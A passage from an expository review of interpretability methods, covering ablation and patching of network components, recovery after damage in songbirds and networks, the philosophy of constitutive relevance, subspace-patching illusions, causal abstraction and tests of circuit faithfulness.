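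Otchy and colleagues attribute the recovery to homeostasis, the tendency of neurons to return to their usual level of activity. They modelled HVC as a chain in which each group of neurons triggers the next. Without input from Nif, many neurons failed to reach the threshold for firing, and the chain often stopped early. When each neuron lowered its threshold until it fired at its normal rate, the chain ran to the end again. The threshold corresponds to the corrector c, and the input from Nif to d. The model reproduces the slower and shorter songs that followed the damage, although other mechanisms could be responsible.

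Rats gave a similar result. Five rats had learned to press a lever twice, 700 milliseconds apart, and silencing their motor cortex with the drug severely disrupted the skill. Yet in an earlier study, rats with permanent damage to the same area performed normally when tested 5 to 10 days later. Neither these rats nor the birds with damage on both sides could have relearned the skill by practising, because the rats had no access to the task in between and the birds had not sung.

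Otchy and colleagues conclude that Nif and the motor cortex are permissive for these skills. The behaviour needs their activity at the time, but these areas don't supply essential information about how to perform it, as an instructive area would. Both measurements are valid, but they show different things. Suddenly silencing Nif shows that HVC was relying on its input, while permanently damaging Nif shows that the song's pattern is stored elsewhere.

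The length of the disturbance may matter too. *Holistic Motor Control of Zebra Finch Song Syllable Sequences* reports that 200-millisecond pulses of light aimed at Nif's nerve endings in HVC had no measurable effect on song when four birds were singing, although the light changed HVC's activity in anaesthetised birds. The pulses may have been too short to disrupt HVC, but the light also acted only on nerve endings and may have been a weaker intervention than the drug.

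A network with frozen weights has no homeostasis, so it doesn't recover after a head is ablated, however many times the prompt is rerun. Waiting therefore can't separate permissive parts from instructive ones, but the choice of replacement value can help. Zero ablation removes both the head's response to the particular input and its average contribution, which later layers may rely on as HVC relies on input from Nif. Optimal ablation replaces the head's output with a suitable constant. If the behaviour fails under zero ablation but survives optimal ablation, the head's role is probably permissive.

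### Recurrent networks that plan

Sokoban is a puzzle game in which a player pushes boxes onto targets in a small maze. The player cannot pull boxes, so one wrong push can make a level impossible to solve. Several studies examine a family of recurrent networks called DRC that learned to play it. The main version, DRC(3,3), has three layers and updates all of them three times, in steps called ticks, before each move. It is small, with 1.29 million parameters.

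*Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (2024) reports that the network's hidden state contains a plan for future moves and that changing this plan changes what the network does. It also introduces an intervention that can alter any single step of the plan on any level. The network sometimes moves in a cycle back to where it began, and the plan read by probes changes 60% faster during these cycles than at other times. The researchers take this as evidence that the network delays irreversible moves while it improves the plan.

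*Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports similar findings for DRC(1,9), which has one layer and nine ticks per move. The researchers gave this network five extra thinking steps (45 ticks) before it acted and used probes to read its plan at each tick. The network seemed to refine the plan over successive ticks. They also used the probes' learned directions to edit the hidden state on levels that offered a shortcut, with randomly initialised probes as a control. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (2025), a later study of the same architecture, accepts that these probes found a causal representation of the plan.

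In a network that revises its plan at every tick, the effect of an edit depends heavily on how long the edit lasts. If the experimenter edits the hidden state at a single tick, the network may undo the edit before the next move. Renewing the edit at every tick holds it in place. If only the renewed edit changes the route, the hidden state affects the behaviour, but the network can rebuild the original plan from the board. If a single edit is enough, the hidden state also works as a memory. Success rates can distinguish these cases only if the experimenter tries both durations.

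A second loop runs through the game. If one edit sends the player a few squares down a longer route, that route may now be the best one available from there, so the player stays on it even if the network has discarded the edited plan. To separate the two loops, an experimenter can hold the board fixed after the edit and check whether the old plan returns over the following ticks.

These interventions show that the plan affects the moves, but not how the network makes the plan. The 2025 study of DRC(1,9) suggests that the network searches from both ends of a route. The 2024 study argues that DRC(3,3) does not generate several complete plans and pick the one with the highest predicted value. The study does not rule out another kind of search. Both accounts are compatible with a plan that improves from tick to tick.

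### State-space models and looped transformers

A state-space model reads text one token at a time and stores what it has read in a state of fixed size. In a simple version, each layer updates its state by

h(t) = A × h(t − 1) + B × x(t)

where x(t) is the layer's input at the current token, and A and B control how much the layer keeps and how much it adds. If an experimenter adds an amount δ to the state while the model reads a fixed text, the change after k further tokens is Aᵏ × δ. With A = 0.9, about 35% of it remains after ten tokens. The disturbance fades at the same rate whatever its size, and nothing pushes back against it. The layer has memory but no corrector. In newer versions A and B depend on the input, so the rate varies from token to token, but on a fixed text the layer still can't respond to the disturbance itself.

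When a model generates its own text, an intervention that alters its internal state can also change the next token, which changes the inputs to every layer at later steps. Running the same intervention on a fixed text and during generation would show how much of its effect passes through the generated text.

Looped transformers, also called recurrent-depth transformers, pass the residual stream through the same block of layers several times before producing a token. Such a model is equivalent to a deeper ordinary transformer in which every repeat of the block has the same weights. "Ablating head 3" is therefore ambiguous, because the head acts once in every round. With eight rounds, an experimenter could ablate it in any of 255 combinations of rounds. Editing the head's weights removes it from every round, while patching its activation can target a single round. A head that matters in round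 2 may be irrelevant in round 7. If the head is ablated only in an early round, later rounds can compensate for the loss, and they can use the same head to do so because it is still intact there. Ablating the head in every round prevents it from compensating for its own loss.

### Resampling a chain of reasoning

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer. Each sentence becomes input for the next, so a change to one sentence can affect the rest, or have no lasting effect if the model corrects it in a later step.

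*Thought Anchors* (2025) measures the importance of single sentences in two ways. For forced-answer importance, the experimenters interrupt the reasoning and make the model answer at once, then compare its answers with and without the sentence. For counterfactual importance, they go back to just before the sentence, let the model write a different one and continue to a new answer. They repeat this many times because the model samples its words partly at random, so two runs can differ even without an intervention.

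They then compare the two sets of final answers by their KL divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another:

KL = Σ p × ln(p / q)

Here p and q are an answer's probabilities in the two sets, and the sum covers every answer. Suppose there are only two answers, and the correct one has probability 0.9 with the original sentence and 0.6 with alternatives. The divergence is 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.6) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.4), or about 0.23. It would be zero if the sentence didn't affect the probabilities.

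Forcing an answer stops the feedback loop, while resampling changes one sentence once and lets the loop continue, so the two methods can disagree. Suppose a model writes "17 × 6 = 112" and corrects this to 102 three sentences later. Forcing an answer right after the mistake would make the sentence look decisive, but resampling it would show little effect because the model usually reaches 102 either way. A sentence such as "Let me try converting to binary first" could show the opposite pattern, because it hardly helps a model that has to answer immediately but determines what the model calculates next.

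*Thought Anchors* found that sentences that organise the reasoning mattered more than those that carry out individual calculations, first in a model with 14 billion parameters and again in one with 8 billion, using the same settings. Feedback is a plausible explanation, since a model can redo a faulty calculation later but may never return to a plan it did not write down. Both models learned from the outputs of a larger reasoning model, DeepSeek's R1, so the result may partly reflect how R1 writes.

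Resampling also replaces a sentence with one that the model could have generated at that point, which may not be true of a sentence edited by hand. But the method doesn't identify which parts of the network are behind an important sentence. To find the attention heads involved, an experimenter would still need to patch activations, and would have to choose whether to patch a head only while the model generates that sentence or for the rest of the answer. Patching for the rest of the answer also disturbs any later step at which the model might detect the change.

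### Recovery through further training

Training can also make up for an ablation. Suppose the correct output is 0 and training minimises the loss ½y². The slope of this loss with respect to c is y, so one step of gradient descent with a learning rate of 0.5 changes c to c − 0.5y, which is exactly the corrector's equation in the worked example. If an experimenter makes a lasting change to d and then trains c, the error halves at each step until the change seems to have had no effect.

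A full recovery after training therefore shows that the rest of the network could learn to work without the ablated component, which may still have been important in the original network. Measuring the damage before any training gives the component's effect in the original network, and the time course of the recovery shows how easily the rest of the network replaces it.

During training, a one-time intervention also differs from a sustained one. If the experimenter damages a head's weights once and then resumes training, the training may repair that head. If they instead overwrite the head's output at every training step, any recovery has to come from other parts of the network. Chhabra and colleagues damaged head 9.9's weights once, and retraining restored its copying. Because nothing kept head 9.9 from recovering, this result can't show whether other heads could have replaced it.

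The training data matter for the same reason that Otchy and colleagues ruled out practice. A model that recovers after training on thousands of IOI sentences may have relearned the task from scratch. If it recovers after training on unrelated text instead, the rest of the network probably still had the ability and needed only a small adjustment, as HVC seems to have.

Behaviour can also recover while the underlying neural activity remains altered. *Recovery of a learned behavior despite partial restoration of neuronal dynamics* describes songbirds in which experimenters permanently muted a large share of HVC's inhibitory neurons. The song stayed severely disrupted for 30 to 90 days, far longer than after the loss of Nif, and then returned nearly to its original form. But single neurons in HVC still fired less than normal when the birds were not singing, and one type of slow rhythm remained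 unusually strong. A retrained network may likewise produce its old outputs through a different computation. A researcher who wants to identify the original circuit has to study a copy saved before the ablation, because the retrained network may no longer contain that circuit.

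## Parts and wholes that change at the same time

Unrolling a feedback loop works because each step happens after the one that caused it, but a whole and its parts change at the same time. For example, when something touches a *Mimosa* plant, cells at the base of its leaves release potassium ions, lose pressure and collapse, and the leaves fold. The folding consists of these changes in the cells, so it does not happen after them.

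Synchronic dependence holds between things that change together because one consists of the other or follows from it by definition. It runs in one direction. A plant's leaves cannot fold differently unless something in their tissue behaves differently, but a few extra ions in the tissue may not affect the folding. Similarly, the average of two numbers cannot change unless at least one of the numbers does, but the numbers can change without affecting the average if one rises by as much as the other falls.

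Neural networks contain many wholes that change at the same time as their parts. For example, an attention layer's output is the sum of its heads' outputs, and a feature is a combination of neurons.

### The objection to intervening on a whole

Craver's 2007 criterion requires an ideal intervention on the behaviour of the whole that changes the part. Every route from an ideal intervention to the outcome has to go through the target. Baumgartner and Gebharter argue that no intervention on a whole can meet this requirement, and they use the *Mimosa* to show why:

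1. Suppose an experimenter does something that changes how the leaves fold.
2. The folding cannot change unless one of its parts does, so the experimenter has also changed a part, such as the release of potassium.
3. This could have happened in one of three ways. The change in the folding caused the change in the potassium, the potassium caused the change in the folding, or the experimenter's action reached each of them by its own route.
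4. A whole and its parts overlap in space and time, and on the usual view overlapping things do not cause one another. That leaves only the separate routes.
5. The action therefore reached the potassium by a route that does not go through the folding, so it was not an ideal intervention on the folding.

An intervention that changes its target and also changes something else by a separate route is called fat-handed, like a hand too big to press one key at a time. Touching the plant is fat-handed, and so is anything else that makes its leaves fold. More precise instruments would not help, because the argument depends on what a whole is. If Craver's criterion requires something impossible, no part can meet it, and mechanisms have no components.

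The objection concerns only the half of the criterion that involves intervening on wholes. Baumgartner and Gebharter accept that an intervention on a part, such as blocking the potassium channels, can be ideal. Felipe Romero reached a similar conclusion about wholes in *Why there isn't inter-level causation in mechanisms* (2015).

One way out is to drop step 4. The philosopher Bert Leuridan accepts that wholes and parts cause each other, which makes being a component a special kind of causation. This creates a loop that few philosophers of mechanism have been willing to accept, in which the folding causes the potassium release and the potassium release causes the folding, with no delay in either direction. Craver and Bechtel had argued in 2007 that causes act only within a level, and that apparent causation between levels is a hybrid of these causes and the relation between the whole and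 its parts.

Gualtiero Piccinini disputes a different part of the argument in *A Note on Constitutive Relevance in Mechanisms*, on The Brains Blog. He argues that someone who pushes a cart full of groceries also pushes the groceries, but there is only one push. Counting one route to the cart and another to the groceries would be like counting one person twice because he has two names. Krickel, another philosopher of mechanism, replies in the comments that the number of routes hardly matters, because the argument needs only an intervention that inevitably changes two variables at once when neither causes the other. The push does that however many routes we count.

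### What a looser definition costs

James Woodward later loosened his definition of an ideal intervention, which Craver had used, so that an intervention on a whole may also change the parts the whole depends on. Under the new definition, touching the *Mimosa* counts as an intervention on the folding.

Woodward's test for a cause requires everything else to stay fixed. Baumgartner and Gebharter show that the looser version, which exempts a whole's parts, counts changing the folding as a cause of the potassium release, a conclusion most philosophers wanted to avoid. Baumgartner and Gebharter therefore add the condition that, for X to cause Y, some intervention must change X strictly before Y changes. A whole and its parts change together, so they fail this condition and do not count as cause and effect.

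The definitions are now consistent, but the test is no longer useful as evidence. Suppose an experimenter touches the plant and finds that the folding and the potassium release both change. The potassium release may be part of the folding, or the touch may have affected two separate things. Both hypotheses predict the same results for every experiment of this kind. The strict requirement was meant to exclude the second hypothesis, which the looser one allows.

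Krickel adds that the looser definition is circular as a test. The exemption applies only to the parts that a whole depends on. To know that an intervention qualifies, the experimenter must already know that the whole depends on the part in question, which the experiment was meant to test.

### Coupling that nobody can break

Baumgartner and Gebharter propose treating this difficulty as evidence. If the folding and the events in the cells, such as the potassium release, are separate effects of the touch, someone should eventually find a cause that affects one without the other. If those events make up the folding, any change to the folding will also change at least one of them. Repeated failure to find a way to change the folding without changing any of the events is therefore a reason to believe that they make it up.

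The No De-Coupling theory, which Baumgartner and Casini set out in 2017 and defended in 2025, develops this into a full definition. A part is a component of a phenomenon if it belongs to some set that meets four conditions:

- **Parthood:** what the members of the set do is part of the phenomenon in space and time.
- **Coupling:** every known cause of the phenomenon also causes a change in at least one member of the set.
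- **Minimality:** no member could leave the set without breaking the coupling.
- **No de-coupling:** the coupling survives however many further causes of the phenomenon researchers take into account.

A purely causal model can reproduce any finite set of results, because we can always add another common cause to it. But it doesn't explain why every new cause turns out to be a common cause. Baumgartner and Casini treat the part–whole relation as the best explanation of that pattern.

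The theory cannot settle conclusively whether a part is a component. A single cause that changes the phenomenon without changing any part in the set would refute the coupling, but repeatedly failing to find such a cause does not prove that none exists. Excluding a part is also inconclusive, because a part that fails in one set might belong to another.

Krickel, in *Saving the Mutual Manipulability Account of Constitutive Relevance* (2018), doubts that scientists reason in this way, and asks how the approach identifies individual parts. If someone stops a moving car by smashing it with a huge hammer, the blow changes both the driving and the windscreen, but the windscreen is not part of what makes the car go. Baumgartner and Gebharter's version has trouble excluding the windscreen because their condition applies to a set as a whole, and a set can meet it while containing an irrelevant part.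 The minimality condition seems to solve this, because even with the windscreen removed from the set, anything that changes the driving will still change the engine, the wheels or some other remaining part.

Another of Krickel's objections is harder to answer. An action potential, the electrical pulse of a neuron, rises, peaks, falls and then leaves the cell briefly unable to fire. Different ion channels matter at different stages. With a theory that represents the whole pulse by one variable, we can establish that a channel is part of the pulse, but not which stage the channel helps to explain.

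### Dividing the whole into stages

Krickel's alternative avoids simultaneous change by dividing the phenomenon in time. A part is a component if an earlier stage of the phenomenon causes the part's activity, and that activity causes a later stage. No stage overlaps with the activity it causes, so ordinary causal experiments apply.

Her example is a mouse swimming through cloudy water to find a hidden platform. If an experimenter had put the mouse in at a different place, activity in its hippocampus, a brain region that builds maps of space, would have differed a little later. If that activity had differed, the mouse would have reached the platform at a different time. The hippocampus is therefore a component. The mouse's stomach normally is not, because changing where the mouse started would not have affected its stomach, and changing its stomach would not have affected when it reached the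 platform.

A component that acts at the start or end of a phenomenon seems to be a problem for Krickel's approach, since nothing in the phenomenon comes before or after it. She answers that we can divide the first or last stage further. On The Brains Blog, though, she concedes that her approach may not cover every case. A car's wheels turn at the same time as the car moves, and dividing the journey more finely does not separate the two.

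In a transformer, her account works well for a head in the middle of a forward pass, because earlier layers affect what the head reads and what it writes affects later layers. But a forward pass can't be divided into ever smaller steps. A layer's output is the sum of its heads' outputs, and that sum has no intermediate stages.

### Whether experiments show anything beyond causes

Craver and his co-authors avoided the objection in 2021 by intervening on the input instead of the whole. Şerban's *Rethinking interlevel experiments* (2026) argues, as Baumgartner and Casini do, that this leaves no separate relation between parts and wholes to discover. It examines classic work on action potentials and concludes that experiments that intervene on the input consistently establish causal mediation and don't require a further relation.

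This is a marked change from *Constitutive Relevance in Interlevel Experiments* (2020), in which Şerban and Holm defended the No De-Coupling theory as the better description of research on memory. That research connects an animal's learning to changes in the strength of its synapses, and those changes to the behaviour of molecules. Şerban and Holm held that inferring a part–whole relation from a failure to separate the levels fits these experiments better than Craver's original criterion does.

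Kistler (2025), in *Constitution and Causation in Mechanisms*, agrees that the experiments reveal only causes, but keeps the part–whole relation. He argues that levels disappear without it. If a mechanism is only the causal chain between its input and output, then each neuron in that chain is only a chain of molecular events. Repeating this reasoning leaves a single chain at the lowest level, and "neuron" and "worm" are just labels for stretches of it. But biologists prod whole worms and record from whole neurons, and Kistler takes their ability to manipulate these things as a strong reason to think they are real.

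He proposes building a model in two steps. Researchers first establish causal relations, using tools suited to the size of what they are studying, such as a probe for the worm's head and an electrode for a neuron. They then add part–whole relations based on where and when each activity occurs. If a neuron lies inside the worm, fires between the touch and the retreat, and carries the effect of the touch to the retreat, they may add it to the model as a component of the retreat.

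This fits neural networks rather well. The architecture determines which heads belong to which layer, and defining a feature as a direction determines which neurons make it up, so researchers don't need experiments to discover either relation. But the argument from manipulation is weak here, because an experimenter can write a value into any direction in a layer's activations, including one chosen at random. Successfully manipulating a feature is therefore little evidence that it functions as a unit in the network.

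Kistler also criticises a later proposal by Baumgartner, Casini and Krickel. They hold that a part is a component if some intervention directly changes only that part's activity at its level and changes the whole at the same moment. Kistler objects that such interventions are rarely possible in living things. A harsh touch to the head of *C. elegans* sets off several types of sensory neuron in parallel, and the neurons further along the chain respond only indirectly. In an artificial neural network, the condition is easy to meet because patching can target a single head. But it does very little to distinguish components there, because every head that writes anything changes its layer's output at the same moment.

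### A layer and its heads

Write o₁ to o₁₂ for the outputs of the twelve heads in one layer of GPT-2 small. Leaving out a constant that the layer always adds, its output is

Attn(h) = o₁ + o₂ + … + o₁₂

If we allow the looser kind of intervention, every head meets both halves of the 2007 criterion with respect to this sum. Changing a head changes the sum, and an experimenter can change the sum by changing that head. Every head also qualifies as a component under the No De-Coupling theory, because all twelve belong to the minimal set. These results correctly identify what the layer's output consists of, but not which heads matter to the model's behaviour, since a head may write a vector that no later part of the model uses.

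In software, an experimenter can let all twelve heads in a layer run, then overwrite their sum while leaving their recorded outputs unchanged. This changes the next stage's input, which the heads normally determine, and cuts the connection between the two. It looks like an intervention on the layer alone, but the new value is no longer the sum of the heads.

Later stages of the forward pass read only the residual stream, which contains the sum of the heads' outputs, so any two settings of the heads with the same sum produce the same result. Setting this layer's output to the vector v therefore has a single effect for a given prompt. Setting the layer to add 2 directly to the logit difference may not, because many different vectors would do that and later layers may respond differently to each.

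Researchers also can't simply add up the effects of overlapping components. Suppose patching a whole layer lowers the logit difference by 0.5, and patching one of its heads also lowers it by 0.5. These results do not show a total reduction of 1.0, because the two measurements may well be of the same effect. A ranking that lists layers and heads side by side would then count that effect twice.

### Setting a feature to a value

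Features cause more trouble than layers, because later parts of the network need not read a feature as a unit. Take two neurons, n₁ and n₂, and define a feature as their average:

f = (n₁ + n₂)/2

Both neurons start at 1, so their average, f, is 1. An experimenter who wants to know what happens when f is 3 can set the neurons to any two values that add up to 6. Suppose the output equals n₁.

| How the experimenter sets f to 3 | n₁ | n₂ | Output | Change in output |
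|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raise both neurons equally | 3 | 3 | 3 | +2 |
| Raise only n₁ | 5 | 1 | 5 | +4 |
| Raise only n₂ | 1 | 5 | 1 | 0 |

In all three cases f goes from 1 to 3 and nothing else about the network changes. Setting the neurons to −9 and 15 also makes f equal 3, but lowers the output by 10. The effect of f is therefore undefined until the experimenter specifies what values to give the neurons.

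The same ambiguity arises in medicine. *Causal Inference of Ambiguous Manipulations* (Spirtes and Scheines, 2004) discusses total cholesterol, which combines a type that promotes heart disease with one that does not. The effect of a given rise in a patient's total depends on which type rose.

Steering a model usually means adding a multiple of the feature's own direction, which here raises both neurons equally. Measured by the sum of squared changes, this is the smallest change that works, at 2² + 2² = 8 compared with 4² = 16 for moving one neuron alone. This makes it a convenient convention, but the network's own activations may not change this way. If n₂ stays at 1 on all ordinary text and only n₁ varies, the model is in state (5, 1) when f is 3, and never in state (3, 3).

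The neuron n₂ also shows that mutual manipulability proves little here. Changing n₂ changes f, and raising f in the usual way changes n₂, but the output does not depend on n₂. The two-way dependence follows from the definition of f and would hold for any neuron included in the average.

### The subspace-patching illusion

In subspace patching, an experimenter copies only one direction of an activation from another prompt. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) showed that this can produce the expected change in behaviour through a pathway the model does not normally use.

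A network with three neurons is enough to show how. For an input x, neuron a equals x but nothing reads it, neuron b is always 0, and neuron c equals x. The output is

y = 2b + c

Information about x therefore reaches the output only through c. An experimenter who does not know this patches the feature g = (a + b)/2 from a run with x = 5 into a run with x = 1.

| Run | a | b | c | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
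| Original, x = 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Other input, x = 5 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Patch the feature g | 3 | 2 | 1 | 5 |
| Patch neurons a and b completely | 5 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Patch neuron c | 1 | 0 | 5 | 5 |

The feature is 0.5 in the original run and 2.5 in the other, so the patch raises it by 2, by adding 2 to both a and b. The output changes to 5, as it would if g carried the input. But b is now 2, a value it doesn't take on any input. The patch has combined a, which tracks the input but doesn't affect the output, with b, which could affect the output but is dormant. Neither neuron carries the input to the output, as g seems to.

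The fourth row of the table shows this. Copying both neurons in full includes everything the feature patch copied and more, yet it has no effect. Makelov and colleagues found the same pattern in GPT-2 small on the IOI task. They trained a direction to produce the desired output when patched, in the MLP of layer 8, which sits between the S-inhibition heads and the name movers. Patching that direction moved the model towards the other name, but patching the entire layer did not.

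They also tested the direction by removing the part of it that later weights ignore and patching what was left. In the small network, this leaves only b, which is 0 in both runs, so patching it has no effect. In GPT-2 small, most of the effect disappeared. A direction in the residual stream, where the S-inhibition heads write their signal, kept most of its effect under the same test. Makelov and colleagues also found illusory directions in factual recall, and they connect these to the finding that researchers can often change a fact by editing a layer that does not seem to store it.

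In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (2024), Wu, Geiger and colleagues argue that explanations everyone would consider correct can count as illusions under this definition, so the test may reject directions that the model uses. They attribute the illusions found in practice to how Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated the directions.

The reply is right that having an ignored part proves little. Most directions in a large network have some part that the next weights ignore, because the network need not write information in the same direction it reads it. Stronger evidence is that the remaining part hardly varies on natural prompts, but this depends on the prompts. A pathway that is inactive on IOI sentences might be active on other text, as the backup name movers are. Recording the direction on a wide range of text would help to show whether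 this is the case. Until then, a subspace patch that works while the whole-layer patch fails is better evidence that the network could use the pathway than that it does.

### Causal abstraction

The instruction "set f to 3" is ambiguous because it specifies the whole but not the parts. Causal abstraction, which Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021) applied to language models in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*, requires the researcher to specify the parts. The researcher writes down a simple algorithm that the network might be following, then specifies which internal state of the network corresponds to each value of each variable. Each intervention on a variable in the algorithm then has a definite counterpart in the network. The algorithm is a good abstraction if the two interventions always lead to matching results.

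Under this approach, it no longer matters that interventions on wholes are fat-handed, because the researcher defines the change in f as a change in the neurons and so does not try to change f alone.

Applied to the two neurons, each way of setting f yields a different algorithm, and each algorithm is correct under its own map.

| State that represents a given value of f | Algorithm for the output | Output when f = 3 |
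|---|---|---|
| n₁ = f, n₂ = f | y = f | 3 |
| n₁ = 2f − 1, n₂ = 1 | y = 2f − 1 | 5 |
| n₁ = 1, n₂ = 2f − 1 | y = 1 | 1 |

The usual experiment is an interchange intervention, which takes the new value from a real run. Suppose that a network adds three numbers, and a researcher thinks that it adds the first two before adding the third. The hypothesis includes a guess about where the network stores the first sum. To test it, the researcher:

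1. chooses two inputs, such as (1, 2, 3) and (4, 5, 9);
2. works out what the algorithm would produce for the first input if its intermediate sum came from the second, which is 4 + 5 + 3 = 12;
3. runs the network on the first input, with the activation at the chosen place copied from the second;
4. checks whether the network answers 12.

If the chosen place held only the first number, the network would answer 4 + 2 + 3 = 9. If it held the sum of the last two, the answer would be 1 + 5 + 9 = 15. One pair of inputs is not always enough to distinguish two hypotheses. With (4, 5, 6) as the second input, a place that held the sum of the last two numbers would also give 12. Researchers therefore repeat the test on many pairs and report how often the network and the algorithm agree, which is called interchange intervention accuracy.

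Activation patching is the same operation on the network, but here the researcher has to predict the result of each patch from an explicit algorithm, which is more demanding than checking whether the score went up or down. Taking values from real runs also limits the choice of map. If n₁ and n₂ are always equal on real inputs, copying both neurons from a run in which f is 3 can only give (3, 3).

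This protection weakens when the researcher copies a single direction, because the rest of the activation comes from a different run and the combination may be new. Distributed alignment search, which produced the illusory direction in GPT-2 small, belongs to this framework and trains the map to maximise interchange intervention accuracy. A high score on that measure therefore cannot by itself rule out an illusion.

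### Maps that fit any algorithm

The table of three algorithms can be extended without limit. Pick any function g, and let the value f correspond to the state

n₁ = g(f), n₂ = 2f − g(f)

The average of the two neurons is still f, and the output is g(f). The same two neurons now implement y = f², y = 10f − 9 or any other function the researcher prefers, because the function comes entirely from the map. Both example functions agree with the network at the starting point, where f and the output are both 1.

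Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove a far more general result in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*. Under fairly mild assumptions, any network can be aligned with any algorithm if the map can be any function. The proof relies mainly on the fact that a network's hidden states usually still differ whenever its inputs differ. A flexible enough map can therefore identify the input from the hidden state and compute the value the algorithm's variable would have, even if the network itself never computes that variable. The map can then select a hidden state that makes the later layers produce the required output.

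They showed this on language models with random weights, which could not do the IOI task. With a powerful enough map, interchange intervention accuracy still reached 100%.

Most studies avoid the problem by allowing only linear maps, which treat each variable as a direction or a small set of directions. This assumes that networks store information linearly. If a network stores a variable in a more complicated way, a linear map will miss it, and the researcher will wrongly reject a correct algorithm. Allowing more complicated maps raises the accuracy but makes it weaker evidence for the algorithm, and Sutter and colleagues see no principled way to decide how complicated the maps should be. Linear maps can still mislead, since the illusory direction in GPT-2 small came from the simplest kind of linear map.

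The result with random weights suggests a useful control: running the same search on an untrained copy of the model, with the same kind of map and the same amount of data. If the untrained copy scores as well as the trained one, the accuracy comes from the map. If it scores much worse, the trained network must be contributing something, though its dormant pathways may still account for part of the difference. Fixing the kind of map before seeing any results also prevents researchers from adding flexibility until their preferred algorithm fits.

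## Testing a whole circuit

Tests of single parts and small groups produce a list of likely components. The list then needs its own test, because it may omit a backup or include a part that serves every task the network performs.

### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

Wang and colleagues judged their circuit for indirect object identification (IOI) by three criteria. M is the full model, C is the circuit, and F is the average logit difference. To measure F(C), they let the circuit's heads run normally and replaced the outputs of all other heads with averages. M \ K is the model without the parts in the set K.

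- **Faithfulness:** |F(M) − F(C)| should be small.
- **Completeness:** |F(C \ K) − F(M \ K)| should be small for every set K of parts taken from the circuit.
- **Minimality:** for every part v of the circuit, there should be some set K of the circuit's other parts for which |F(C \ (K ∪ {v})) − F(C \ K)| is large.

Suppose a model has two identical branches, A and B, each a chain of several parts. The model outputs 1 if at least one branch works and 0 otherwise. The table compares a circuit that contains only A with one that contains both.

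| Test | Circuit with A only | Circuit with A and B |
|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness: run the circuit alone | Circuit 1, model 1, gap 0 | Circuit 1, model 1, gap 0 |
| Completeness: remove A from circuit and model | Circuit 0, model 1, gap 1 | Circuit 1, model 1, gap 0 |
| Minimality: remove one part of A | Output falls from 1 to 0 | Output falls from 1 to 0 if B is already gone |

The circuit with only A is perfectly faithful and minimal, and only the completeness test shows that it omits B. The last row illustrates why the minimality test lets the experimenter remove other parts first. If B were still working, removing a part of A would change nothing, and A would look unnecessary.

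The IOI circuit kept 87% of the model's logit difference of 3.56, leaving a faithfulness gap of 0.46. Wang and colleagues compared it with a simpler circuit that had no backup or negative name movers. The simpler circuit's gap was only 0.1, which made it the better circuit by faithfulness alone. But when the researchers removed random sets of heads, or whole classes such as the name movers, the full model kept far more of the behaviour than the simpler circuit did.

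The 26-head circuit passed those checks but failed a harder one. A greedy search that built K one head at a time to maximize the completeness gap found sets with a gap of up to 3.09, or 87% of the original logit difference. The simpler circuit did about as badly. The sets mixed heads from several classes, and Wang and colleagues could not interpret them. Since 26 heads have about 67 million subsets, passing on a sample of them is fairly weak evidence of completeness. Every head passed the minimality test, although some changed the result by only about 1% of the original logit difference.

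### Components and background conditions

The whole network is always perfectly faithful and complete, so those two criteria cannot exclude any part of it. Minimality excludes parts that make no difference, but not a part that everything passes through. GPT-2 small's first MLP would easily meet the minimality criterion, since the model cannot do the IOI task without it.

Such a part may be a background condition, which the behaviour needs but which performs none of the steps specific to that behaviour. What counts as background depends partly on the replacement value. Wang and colleagues averaged each head's output over sentences with the same template and three unrelated names. These averages preserve the grammar and the fact that a name should come next, but not the repetition of one name. Averages over IOI sentences would also have preserved the repetition, so the experiment would have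 treated part of the task as background.

*Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) describes a transformer whose circuit depends on the ablation method. The transformer is compiled from a known program that reports, at each position, the proportion of characters so far that are "x". One connection carries only the token positions, which are the same for every input. Resampling the connection from another input therefore changes nothing and leaves it out of the circuit, whereas zero ablation destroys the positions, so the connection is included.

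An earlier benchmark scored three search methods that resample against the zero-ablation circuit, and all three seemed to make mistakes. When Miller and colleagues scored them against the resampling circuit instead and had them all search for connections, all three recovered it perfectly. More data would not settle which circuit is right, because the researcher has to decide whether a constant that the behaviour relies on is part of what is being explained.

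Replacing the first MLP's output with other values cannot show whether it belongs to the circuit, because its output varies with the prompt. For parts like this, the researcher needs to compare the results with those for other parts or other tasks.

#### Random sets of the same size

The simplest control is to score many random sets with as many parts as the circuit and subtract their average from the circuit's score. Random sets can score high. In *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, Asiaee (2026) tested a small network that recognises handwritten digits, keeping 256 of the 512 neurons in one layer. Under mild interventions, a random half agreed with the full network 95.4% of the time, compared with 99.0% for the neurons whose activity varied most. A circuit that scored 95% on this test would therefore do no better than a random set. Under much stronger interventions, agreement fell to 52.1%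 for the random half and 68.9% for the most variable neurons.

Several of the studies described earlier used random controls, including *Conditional Co-Ablation* and the removal-and-recovery search in Pythia-410M. But removing a part that every task depends on also does far more damage than removing a random part, so doing better than random controls does not show that a circuit is specific to its task.

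#### A grid of circuits and tasks

Double dissociation tests specificity directly, and *The Neuroscience Lens* extends it to any number of circuits. The researcher removes each circuit in turn and measures the damage to every task. The percentages in the grid below are invented to show how to read it.

| What the researcher removes | Damage to IOI | Damage to Greater-Than | Damage to subject–verb agreement |
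|---|---|---|---|
| IOI circuit | 80% | 5% | 10% |
| Greater-Than circuit | 10% | 70% | 5% |
| Agreement circuit | 5% | 10% | 75% |
| First MLP | 95% | 90% | 90% |

Disrupting each circuit in the first three rows mainly damages that circuit's own task. The last row is high throughout, which indicates a general-purpose part. A column high throughout would mean that many circuits contribute to one task, or perhaps that the task is easy to disrupt. The choice of tasks also matters, because a circuit will look specific if the other tasks have almost nothing in common with its own.

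If disabling a head also harms a second task, the head may still have a specific role rather than being only a background condition. Part of the IOI circuit in GPT-2 medium, for example, also copies items from lists, and it may do the same specific job in both tasks. Researchers have to examine what the head does in each task to distinguish a shared job from general support.

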